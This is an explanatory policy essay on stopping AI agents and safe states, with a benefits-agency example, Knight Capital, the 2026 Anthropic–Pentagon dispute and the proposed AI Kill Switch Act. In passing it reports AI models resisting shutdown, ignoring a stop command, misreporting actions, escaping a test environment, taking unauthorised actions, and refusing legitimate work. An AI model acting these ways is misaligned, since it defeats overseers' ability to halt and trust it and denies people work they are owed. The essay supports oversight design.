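Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a stop that leaves a high-risk system in a safe state. A safe state is the condition in which the stopped system does the least harm. Identifying it requires knowing how people will be affected while the system is stopped, and how soon.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to adjust a pump that delivers a drug to maintain a patient's blood pressure. If the stop button switches off the pump, the patient's blood pressure may collapse within minutes. Keeping the pump at its last rate is safer unless that rate was the mistake that led someone to press the button. A better safe state might be a rate that a doctor set beforehand for this patient, with an alarm that brings a nurse to take over. That state is safe only if a nurse arrives soon, so the hospital's staffing is part of the design. By contrast, the hospital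 can simply switch off a system that drafts discharge letters and have doctors write them.

A self-driving car usually has to keep driving for a while before it can stop safely. If it stops in the fast lane, another car may hit it, so it should slow down, warn other drivers and pull out of traffic. It needs enough working sensors and steering to do this, which is a reason to have a backup that doesn't depend on the main system. If the backup has also failed, stopping in the lane may be the least bad option. The car therefore needs a ranked list of safe states and a way to tell which of them it can still reach.

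At the benefits agency, harm builds up over days, and the safe state depends on the action. If the agent stops proposing suspensions, payments continue and the agency can try to recover any it did not owe, but if it stops restoring payments, people go without money they are entitled to. In the safe state, therefore, existing payments continue, no new suspension takes effect on the agent's evidence, and caseworkers restore payments by hand.

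The agency should check that it has enough staff for this. Forty restorations a day at 20 minutes each take 800 minutes. Its three caseworkers have 1,080 productive minutes a day between them, which is enough because they no longer have to review the agent's work. Checking all 2,000 daily claims at the same speed would take about 111 caseworkers, so those checks have to wait. The agent normally proposes 100 suspensions a day, 90 of which are justified, so a stop of five working days would delay about 450 justified suspensions. That is expensive, but much easier to put right than hundreds of wrongful suspensions.

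### Why the stop must work outside the agent's software

If the stop is part of the agent's own program, whatever breaks the agent may also break the stop. Typing "stop" into the agent is even less reliable because the model may not comply, as the safety researcher found when her agent deleted her messages. In tests, some AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. A stop outside the agent's reach works the same way whether the problem is a frozen program, an attacker or the model, so the agency doesn't need to know how likely its own model is to interfere.

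The agency's main stop works best in the payment system, which can refuse every instruction from the agent's account. The agent should have no permission to change the stop, its own access rights or the logs. The payment system should also keep the count that triggers an automatic pause, because a faulty agent may misreport its actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

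An agency can also make the agent's access depend on a signal that the operators' console renews every minute. If the console fails or loses its connection, the payment system stops accepting the agent's instructions. This suits the benefits agent because a needless pause does little harm. It would be a poor design for the hospital pump unless the pump switched to the doctor's set rate when it lost the signal.

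The stop should also work without the provider's help. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, advises that a firm using an outside provider's trading software should be able to suspend or end the trading without that provider's consent or intervention. The benefits agency needs the same power over its agent.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

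Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, is one of the best-documented examples of a firm that could not stop its own trading software. The software did not use AI. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

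Knight's router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. A function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the router's servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

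In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Over several days from 27 July, Knight installed the code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed.

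The first signs were 97 emails that an internal system sent to staff from about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, before the market opened. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and, without the counter, kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded those orders as complete but did not pass this on to the router.

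Senior staff could see that something was wrong because a large volume of shares was building up in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to an order. But the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new shares had come from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display account limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the router. Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

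Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, the team reasonably suspected the newest change and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback made the problem worse because the fault was in the old code. New orders still arrived with the reused setting switched on, and that setting now started Power Peg on those seven servers too.

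In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They could have disconnected the router without understanding Power Peg. If they had done so after five minutes, Knight would have made about 440,000 trades instead of 4 million, assuming a steady rate. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

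Knight had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### What trading rules require

The US already had a rule against this kind of failure. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders exceeding a preset credit or capital limit, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also reject orders with the wrong price or size and orders that look like duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over them. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the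 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The binding US rule concentrates on preventing bad orders from being sent and does not mention a kill switch. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, suggests that firms be able to disable an algorithm quickly "with a minimal number of steps". Compliance is still imperfect, and FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA found firms setting unreasonable capital and credit limits.

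EU law requires both limits and a kill function. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm engaged in algorithmic trading must:

- block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume, and cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange;
- have the system disable itself after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff re-enables it;
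- generate an alert within five seconds of an event that may signal disorderly trading;
- be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, and know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from;
- be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, with a plan for managing the orders and positions that remain.

The kill function can stop only unexecuted orders. With one, Knight could have prevented later trades, but it would still have owned the shares it had already bought. The plan for remaining positions therefore matters, and limits applied before an order is sent give stronger protection than a kill function.

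ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that firms can combine switches with procedures instead of connecting every system to a single button, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any chosen group of them. A benefits agency with separate systems for letters and payments could do the same. The lead operator would make one decision, which would be applied to both systems through a prepared checklist or script.

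ESMA's 2026 briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn traders but can be dismissed. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. A trader should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order, just as the benefits agent should not be able to avoid its arrears limit by paying in instalments. ESMA also says firms should consider retesting after changing the kill switch's logic.

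The benefits agency differs from a trading firm, which can express most of its exposure in money and calculate it in real time. The agency can count suspensions just as quickly, but the count does not show which are wrong. Its automatic limits therefore have to be triggered by unusual numbers of suspensions, and people still have to catch faults that produce an ordinary number of bad decisions.

### How much harm happens before the stop works

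The number of people a fault reaches before a stop takes effect is

*harm* = *action rate* × (*detection* + *decision* + *execution* + *run-off*)

Detection is the time until someone notices the fault, and decision is the time that person then takes to decide to stop the system. Execution is the time the stop takes to work. Run-off is how long actions already in progress continue to take effect.

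Suppose a faulty release makes the benefits agent record claimants as having moved abroad, which stops their payments without the official's signature. The agent suspends payments to 5 people a minute. The lead operator takes 20 minutes to notice and spends another 10 trying to reach her manager, although she has the authority to act alone. Stopping the agent takes 1 minute, and suspensions already in the queue continue for another 4. Over those 35 minutes, 175 people lose their payments.

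The agency can compare possible improvements by changing one number at a time.

| Arrangement | Calculation | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 5 × (20 + 10 + 1 + 4) | 175 |
| The stop also holds the queue | 5 × (20 + 10 + 1 + 0) | 155 |
| The operator decides alone in 1 minute | 5 × (20 + 1 + 1 + 4) | 130 |
| An alert halves the detection time | 5 × (10 + 10 + 1 + 4) | 125 |
| The payment system accepts one suspension a minute | 1 × (20 + 10 + 1 + 4) | 35 |
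| The payment system pauses automatically after 50 | The pause takes effect after 10 minutes | 50 |

A faster button would help very little, since pressing it takes only one of the 35 minutes. Limiting the rate helps most in this example because it reduces the harm in every minute. But a slower fault may take longer to notice. At one suspension a minute, it would affect 50 people after 50 minutes if nobody noticed it sooner, so the agency should combine the rate limit with the automatic pause.

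The pause caps the harm at 50 suspensions only if the payment system itself blocks the fifty-first. If the pause only sends the agent a stop instruction while the queue runs for 4 more minutes, another 20 people lose their payments. The count should include every suspended payment, whichever route led to it.

The threshold has to be above the normal rate of suspensions. The official spends 4 minutes on each case, so she can approve at most 15 suspensions an hour, and genuine moves abroad add a few more. A pause triggered by 50 suspensions within an hour should seldom be a false alarm. But a fault that suspended 40 people an hour would never trigger it and could affect 320 in an eight-hour day. The agency also needs a daily limit, perhaps 120, which would stop that fault after three hours at most.

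The formula assumes a steady rate and treats every action during the fault as harmful. If only half the suspensions were wrong, half as many people would be wronged, but the fault would probably take longer to detect.

### Who may stop and who may restart

Many people should be able to pause an agent, but only a few should be able to restart it. At the benefits agency, any operator, the official and the head of IT security should be able to pause the agent without asking anyone. The lead operator remains accountable for making sure that someone pauses it when necessary.

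A rough calculation supports pausing early. Suppose the agency scores the harm of each delayed claim check as 0.01 and each wrongful suspension as 10. A needless one-hour pause delays about 250 checks, for a total harm of 2.5. If the fault is real, waiting 10 minutes to make sure leads to 50 more suspensions, for a total harm of 500. Pausing immediately is therefore better if the chance of a real fault is above about 0.5%. In a hospital, where a needless stop might endanger a patient, staff would need much stronger grounds. Because the threshold depends on these scores, managers should choose them beforehand and turn them into a simple instruction, such as "if suspensions exceed 30 in an hour, pause first and investigate afterwards".

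As with overrides, staff will hesitate to pause or shut down a system if they expect blame for a mistake, so the agency should keep false alarms out of staff appraisals and use them to improve its alerts.

Restarting requires more care because the pressure to resume grows with the backlog. The head of payments feels that pressure most, so the assurance manager, who accepts new releases, should decide. Before the agent resumes, she should confirm that:

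- staff have found the cause or blocked the action it affects;
- they have accounted for every agent that the first one started;
- they have discarded the jobs left in the queue, so that the agent works them out again from current records;
- claimants who wrongly lost their payments have them back, or caseworkers are restoring them.

It is easy to forget to clear the queue before resuming a paused agent. A pause preserves the agent's state, including any wrong conclusions, so resuming with the old queue could release the same suspensions that the operator paused the agent to prevent. The agent should also restart with low limits, which the assurance manager can raise as results come in. If the pause was a false alarm, she or a deputy should be able to restart the agent within the hour, since a slow restart would discourage people from pausing.

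### Rehearsing a stop

A shutdown control that nobody has tested may fail for a simple reason, such as an expired password. The EU's trading rules require firms to review and test their continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting down. Firms must also test whether their systems and controls can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Knight's monitoring screen, which fell behind in heavy trading, shows why this test matters. The rules also require firms to test their contact channels periodically, including outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency.

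The benefits agency can rehearse in a copy of its system with invented claimants. A tester introduces the "moved abroad" fault at 5 suspensions a minute without telling the operators when it will start, and records the four times in the formula. Some rehearsals should take place while the lead operator is at lunch or the provider's support desk is closed. In others, the tester should freeze the agent's software to check that the stop works without it. The tester should keep counting suspensions after the operator presses stop, to measure the run-off and find any agents that are still working.

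Suppose the first rehearsal produces the times in the example, and the operator explains that she spent 10 minutes trying to reach her manager because she wasn't sure she was allowed to act. The agency had already given her that authority on paper. A written trigger and a second rehearsal would probably help more than new software. If her decision time falls to 1 minute, the number of people affected falls from 175 to 130.

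A full rehearsal also includes the work that follows the stop. Caseworkers should restore some payments by hand, and the records manager should produce a list of everyone the fault affected. If only one caseworker were free, correcting 175 suspensions at 3 minutes each would take 525 minutes, and some claimants would have to wait until the next day. After the rehearsals in the copy, the agency should pause the real agent during a quiet hour, since the copy may differ from the live system in ways nobody has noticed. The agency should repeat the rehearsal after any major change to the agent, the payment system or the stop itself.

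### The UK's advice of August 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that a government-backed assessment in July found 19 instances, across 10 test runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attack on an open-source software project. The researchers found no evidence of real-world harm.

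The NCSC's central advice on stopping an agent is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may take more than ending the AI process. The organisation should also be able to restrict network access quickly and cut communication between its agents and the model they run on. At the benefits agency, cutting the link to the model would stop the agent from choosing new steps, but a program it had already started could keep sending letters. Restricting the network would stop that program too, unless the letter system had already accepted the job.

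The NCSC also warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in the technical controls around them, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that the layers still work. It recommends real-time monitoring, named people responsible for what an agent does, and credentials that expire as soon as practical, all of which make an agent quicker to stop. It suggests that organisations might first run agents during office hours, when more people are watching, and extend this to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. For the benefits agency, that means the agent should not work overnight unless someone on duty can stop it.

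The NCSC's August advice is for public bodies as well as companies, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*. It is provisional, and the NCSC intends to replace it with formal guidance. Earlier NCSC guidance, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises, had already told organisations to cover failures, misuse and loss of control of agents in their incident plans. An immediate halt is right for an agent that is attacking a network or suspending people's benefits. For the hospital pump or the car, the same command has to trigger a move to a safe state, and engineers have to build in that response before anyone needs it.

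## When a provider or government can overrule the institution

The benefits agency can stop its agent without the provider's consent, but it may not be the only party that can. The provider can withdraw the agent, the model developer can withdraw the model it runs on, and a government can order either company to do so. Any of them can also prohibit particular uses and allow the rest. Twice in 2026, within hours of a US government decision, institutions lost AI models they were using. The government is still in court with Anthropic over limits on military use.

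### Who should have the last word

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, sets out two positions. One gives special authority to the company that built the model, because it knows the model best and sees its dangers earliest. A bank or hospital, for example, has no good way to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The other gives final authority to the institution that puts an action into effect and answers for it. In Wang's everyday examples, an agent sends a document to an outside law firm, changes a live computer system, or gives a contractor temporary access. The AI company sees only a command, whereas the institution knows whether it has approved the law firm, which services depend on the system, and who may grant the access.

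Wang treats Anthropic as a clear example of the company-centred position. The main evidence is a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei argued that the most capable models should undergo testing and audits, and that releases that fail safety standards should be blocked or reversed. But Amodei was arguing about which models should reach the market, not that Anthropic should decide how customers use them. In a February statement on military use, he accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions.

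Wang favours the institution, which comes out ahead on five of the paper's six criteria. Wang also promotes Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a software design that attaches the institution's approval and the supporting evidence to each action, and concedes that this involvement may bias the comparison. The design's purpose is more or less to meet two of the six criteria: that control carries over between different suppliers' software and that it leaves a complete record.

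A bigger problem is the argument's premise that the institution bears the consequences. The benefits agency answers for a wrongful suspension, but the claimant goes without money. The argument supports giving the agency more say than the AI company, but it gives at least as much support to letting claimants appeal and courts overrule the agency.

### Testing the compromise

Wang ends with a compromise. The AI company decides whether to release a capability, and the institution decides whether a particular action goes ahead. If an action raises both kinds of concern, the company and the institution must agree.

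This works well when the two questions are separate. For example, if the developer trains its model not to write malicious software, the benefits agency loses nothing it needs, and the official still decides every suspension.

But a general limit on a model can also decide individual cases. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts because of a rule written for the general public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew about it, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

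Suppose a new version of the benefits agent's model treats medical records as too sensitive and refuses to read the hospital letters in five claims a day. If the agent then records "no evidence of a hospital stay", the agency could wrongly suspend benefits. If the software instead passes those claims to caseworkers, who need 20 minutes for each, the refusals use up all 100 of their spare minutes. The agency should test each release for refusals and make sure the software never treats a refusal as a finding.

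The compromise is least helpful when both sides have a strong claim. If both must agree, either can veto the action, and the institution objects to the AI company having a veto. The use of Claude in weapons is an example.

### How an AI company enforces its limits

An AI company has several ways to limit its customers, and their effect depends partly on where the model runs.

| Means | What it does | If the institution runs its own copy |
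|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Forbid certain uses by contract | They still bind the institution, but the company may have no way to see a breach |
| Training | Makes the model refuse certain tasks | It still works, because the refusals are part of the model |
| Ranked instructions | Make the model put the company's rules above a customer's | They still work, for the same reason |
| Monitoring | Flags harmful requests and may block them | It works only if the copy includes it |
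| Suspension of access | Ends one customer's use of a model, or everyone's | It does not work, but the company can refuse to supply the next version |

AI companies publish how their models should rank instructions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses that build on the model, then to users. The order is not strict, and a business cannot remove certain protections for users. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also ranks instructions by who gives them.

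If the benefits agent ran on such a model, it would put the developer's rules first, the provider's instructions second, and the official's questions last. The legal order is almost the reverse, since only the official may suspend a benefit. If the provider had told the agent to keep its matching method confidential, the agent might refuse to explain a match to the official who has to justify the suspension. The agency therefore needs to be able to read the provider's instructions and have them changed.

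### The dispute over military use

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed some activities that the commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

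Anthropic's reasons, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records them, were partly about Claude's behavior and partly about the law. Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. Even Wang would leave this kind of knowledge about a model to the company. On surveillance, Anthropic said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On that last point, a company has a weaker claim to decide for a government what the law should allow. It can still decline to take part, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

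The government's main reason was that a private company should have no veto over military operations. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to accept the clause. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives the best version of the government's argument, which is that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

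Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms. If exceptions did require such a call, the company would be approving individual operations, which is much harder to defend than a fixed limit that commanders know about beforehand.

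Anthropic refused the clause. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the supporting memo, the risk was that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic sued in two courts, under two statutes.

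In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The evidence also did not support the memo's warning, because once Anthropic has supplied a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

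The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the California case concerned a statute about sabotage by "an adversary", whereas the statute in the D.C. case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling's test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

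The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy, while Lin had found that the Pentagon was retaliating for speech. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress was worried about foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to other threats.

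On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but this ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

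The argument about operational risk is a good reason for an institution to change suppliers, which both rulings leave the Pentagon free to do, but a poor reason to stop contractors from using the company's products in unrelated work. The rulings also agree more than they seem to about how a developer can influence a system that a customer runs itself. The developer cannot switch the system off remotely, but it can train limits into the model. Testing each new version before accepting it, as the Pentagon already does, therefore protects the customer better than a contractual promise alone.

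### The shutdown of June 2026

In February the government had objected that Anthropic restricted Claude too much, but in June it overruled the company because it feared that people could get around the restrictions on two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep both models from anyone outside the United States and from foreign nationals inside it. According to an official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release.

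Anthropic turned off both models for every customer to make sure it complied with the US order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It probably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. AI Catalog reports that Amazon's cloud service also withdrew the models in all regions, so buying through another company gave customers no protection. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

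A European benefits agency would have lost access to the models under the terms of the government's letter, and an American one would have lost it because of how Anthropic complied, even if neither agency had done anything wrong. The government had not published the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so customers could not read the order that had stopped their systems.

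### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two recent events as reasons for the bill. One was the June shutdown, for which the government had "awkwardly" used an export law. In the other, an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

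The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It covers companies that run such a system or a product containing one, offer the technology to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The benefits agency and a small provider would not be covered, but the model developer probably would.

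The company must be able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It must also report serious incidents within 15 days. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not require the rules to include any of these milder steps.

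**What triggers an order.** The Secretary must determine, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these has happened outside structured testing:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended behaviour by a system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
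- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by removing safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Only one of these triggers requires actual damage. The last is very broad, because it includes a system that disobeys an instruction in any "high-stakes context". It might apply if the benefits agent kept writing to claimants after an operator told it to stop. But the order must be proportionate, so a fault of this size should not justify shutting down the model for everyone.

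The bill might not have covered the events that prompted it. The OpenAI incident began during testing, which the bill's definition excludes, although the break-in took place outside the test environment. The official reason given in June was a claim that someone could bypass a model's safeguards. That is a risk rather than an incident, and the Secretary may issue an order only after an incident.

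A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records as soon as practicable. It must also tell each operator and user, as far as practicable, about the order and how it may affect them. There is no minimum warning period, so the benefits agency might first learn of the order when its agent stops working.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request is considered refused. The company can also appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill gives customers no equivalent right, even though they may suffer most of the disruption.

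The penalty for disobeying an order could be up to $20 million a day, and for other breaches up to $2 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the higher penalty is more than 14 times that amount. Such a company would probably stop too much rather than too little, as Anthropic did in June.

If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

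### Dependent services, abuse and public weights

A shutdown that protects the public from one danger can harm people who depend on the same model. A hospital's drug pump, a bank's fraud checks and a benefits agency's systems might all run on it without being involved in the incident. The bill's milder steps, particularly returning to an earlier version, would help if the government used them. But the government cannot know which state is safe for every customer, so each institution has to work that out for its own system, as the section on shutdown controls explains.

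The Anthropic dispute gives critics a concrete reason to worry about abuse. A court found that officials had used a national-security power to punish a critic. Most of the agencies that Lin found had acted unlawfully did so within hours of the president's announcement. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials from administrations of both parties warn that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would let governments punish any company that fell out of favour. They add that developers may stop building in safeguards if one the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

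Supporters of the Kill Switch Act can reply that a defined power is better than an improvised one. The bill lists triggers, requires a report to Congress and allows judicial review, none of which protected customers in June. This is a fair point, but the bill would leave the export and supply-chain powers in place, and an official could use those to avoid its conditions. A stronger version would let affected institutions ask for a temporary exception and require an independent decision within a day or two.

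Models with public weights are harder to stop because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. A company that only publishes weights, without running an online service, might not be covered by the bill. The bill tells the Secretary to consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions, but new definitions would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

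Copies of a model that run on a customer's own systems raise a similar problem. The bill requires developers to be able to shut down their systems and has no exception for copies on military networks. But Anthropic cannot shut down the models on the Pentagon's systems, and in March the Pentagon called the possibility of such a shutdown an unacceptable risk. The Secretary would have to decide in the rules whether a developer may supply a model that only its customer can shut down.

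### If the benefits agency's model disappears overnight

The 2026 cases suggest different fallbacks for different kinds of withdrawal.

| What happens | What still works | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws its newest model, as in June | The developer's other models | An earlier version that has passed the agency's tests |
| A government bars the agency from using the developer, as in February | Other developers' models | A tested model from a different developer |
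| The provider closes or loses the right to supply the agent | None of the provider's software | Manual procedures and its own copy of the data |
| A new version refuses part of the work | The rest of the agent's work | The old version, or caseworkers who take the refused claims |

An agency can also run a model with public weights on its own computers, so that no developer can withdraw it. The agency would then have to handle security, monitoring and updates itself, and a government could still forbid it to use the model.

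The agency's contract with the provider should cover the following:

- **Dependencies.** The provider names the model, its developer, the company that hosts it, and the countries whose governments could order a stop.
- **Notice.** The provider passes on any order or warning within an hour, at any time of day, and gives at least six months' notice of a withdrawal it chooses itself.
- **Limits.** The provider discloses all usage restrictions, known refusals and its own instructions to the agent. A change to any of them counts as a new release, which the assurance manager can refuse.
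- **Decisions.** Neither the provider nor the model developer approves individual suspensions or exceptions.
- **Backup.** The provider keeps the agent working with a second developer's model and lets the agency test it.
- **Data.** The agency receives a daily copy of unfinished claims, logs and instructions in a form that other software can read.
- **Exit.** Fees stop while the agent is unavailable, and the provider helps the agency move to a replacement.

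These terms cannot prevent a lawful government order, and a small provider may not be able to get matching terms from the model developer. The agency's fallback should therefore work even if every company in the agency's supply chain fails to keep its promises.

On the first morning, the agency can switch to its planned safe state, with suspensions on hold and caseworkers restoring payments by hand. That leaves the caseworkers 280 minutes a day, enough to check 14 claims. Those checks should go to people who have reported being underpaid.

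This is sustainable for a few days but expensive after that. Suppose the outage lasts 20 working days, the agent would have found 90 justified suspensions on each of them, and each claimant receives €40 per working day. Suspensions due on the first day would be 20 days late, those due on the second 19 days late, and so on. Even if the official could clear the whole backlog at once when the outage ended, the agency would have paid out

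90 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) × €40 = €756,000

that it did not owe. If it recovers half and expects one such outage every five years, a backup is worth up to about €75,000 a year to it, before counting underpayments that nobody finds during the outage.

The backup also has to be good enough. Suppose the second developer's model responds correctly in 178 of the 190 paired tests, or 94%. With that sample size, its true rate plausibly lies between about 89% and 96%, so the assurance manager cannot be confident that it meets the 90% threshold. She could let it compare records and flag possible underpayments, but not propose suspensions until it passes a larger test. She should also run the backup on perhaps 20 real claims a day so expired credentials or broken connections show up early.

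Three days after the president's order in February, the US Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The benefits agency can list its own dependencies and alternatives now. It can then disconnect its main model for one quiet morning to see whether the backup starts, whether caseworkers can find the claims the agent left half finished, and which unlisted services also stop working.

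## Finding who is morally responsible after harm

Tested stops and backups limit the harm an AI system can do, but people may still lose their income, health or lives, and they or their families will want to know who is to blame. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns and acts for itself, there may be nobody who meets the conditions for blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

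Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting from ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, and someone who then uses the machine takes responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else because of a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless a flaw made the candle explode.

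Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records which kinds of ground were easy to cross and uses those records to steer. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth never told it to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on things it had learned after landing. Neither had enough control over where the rover drove to deserve blame for it.

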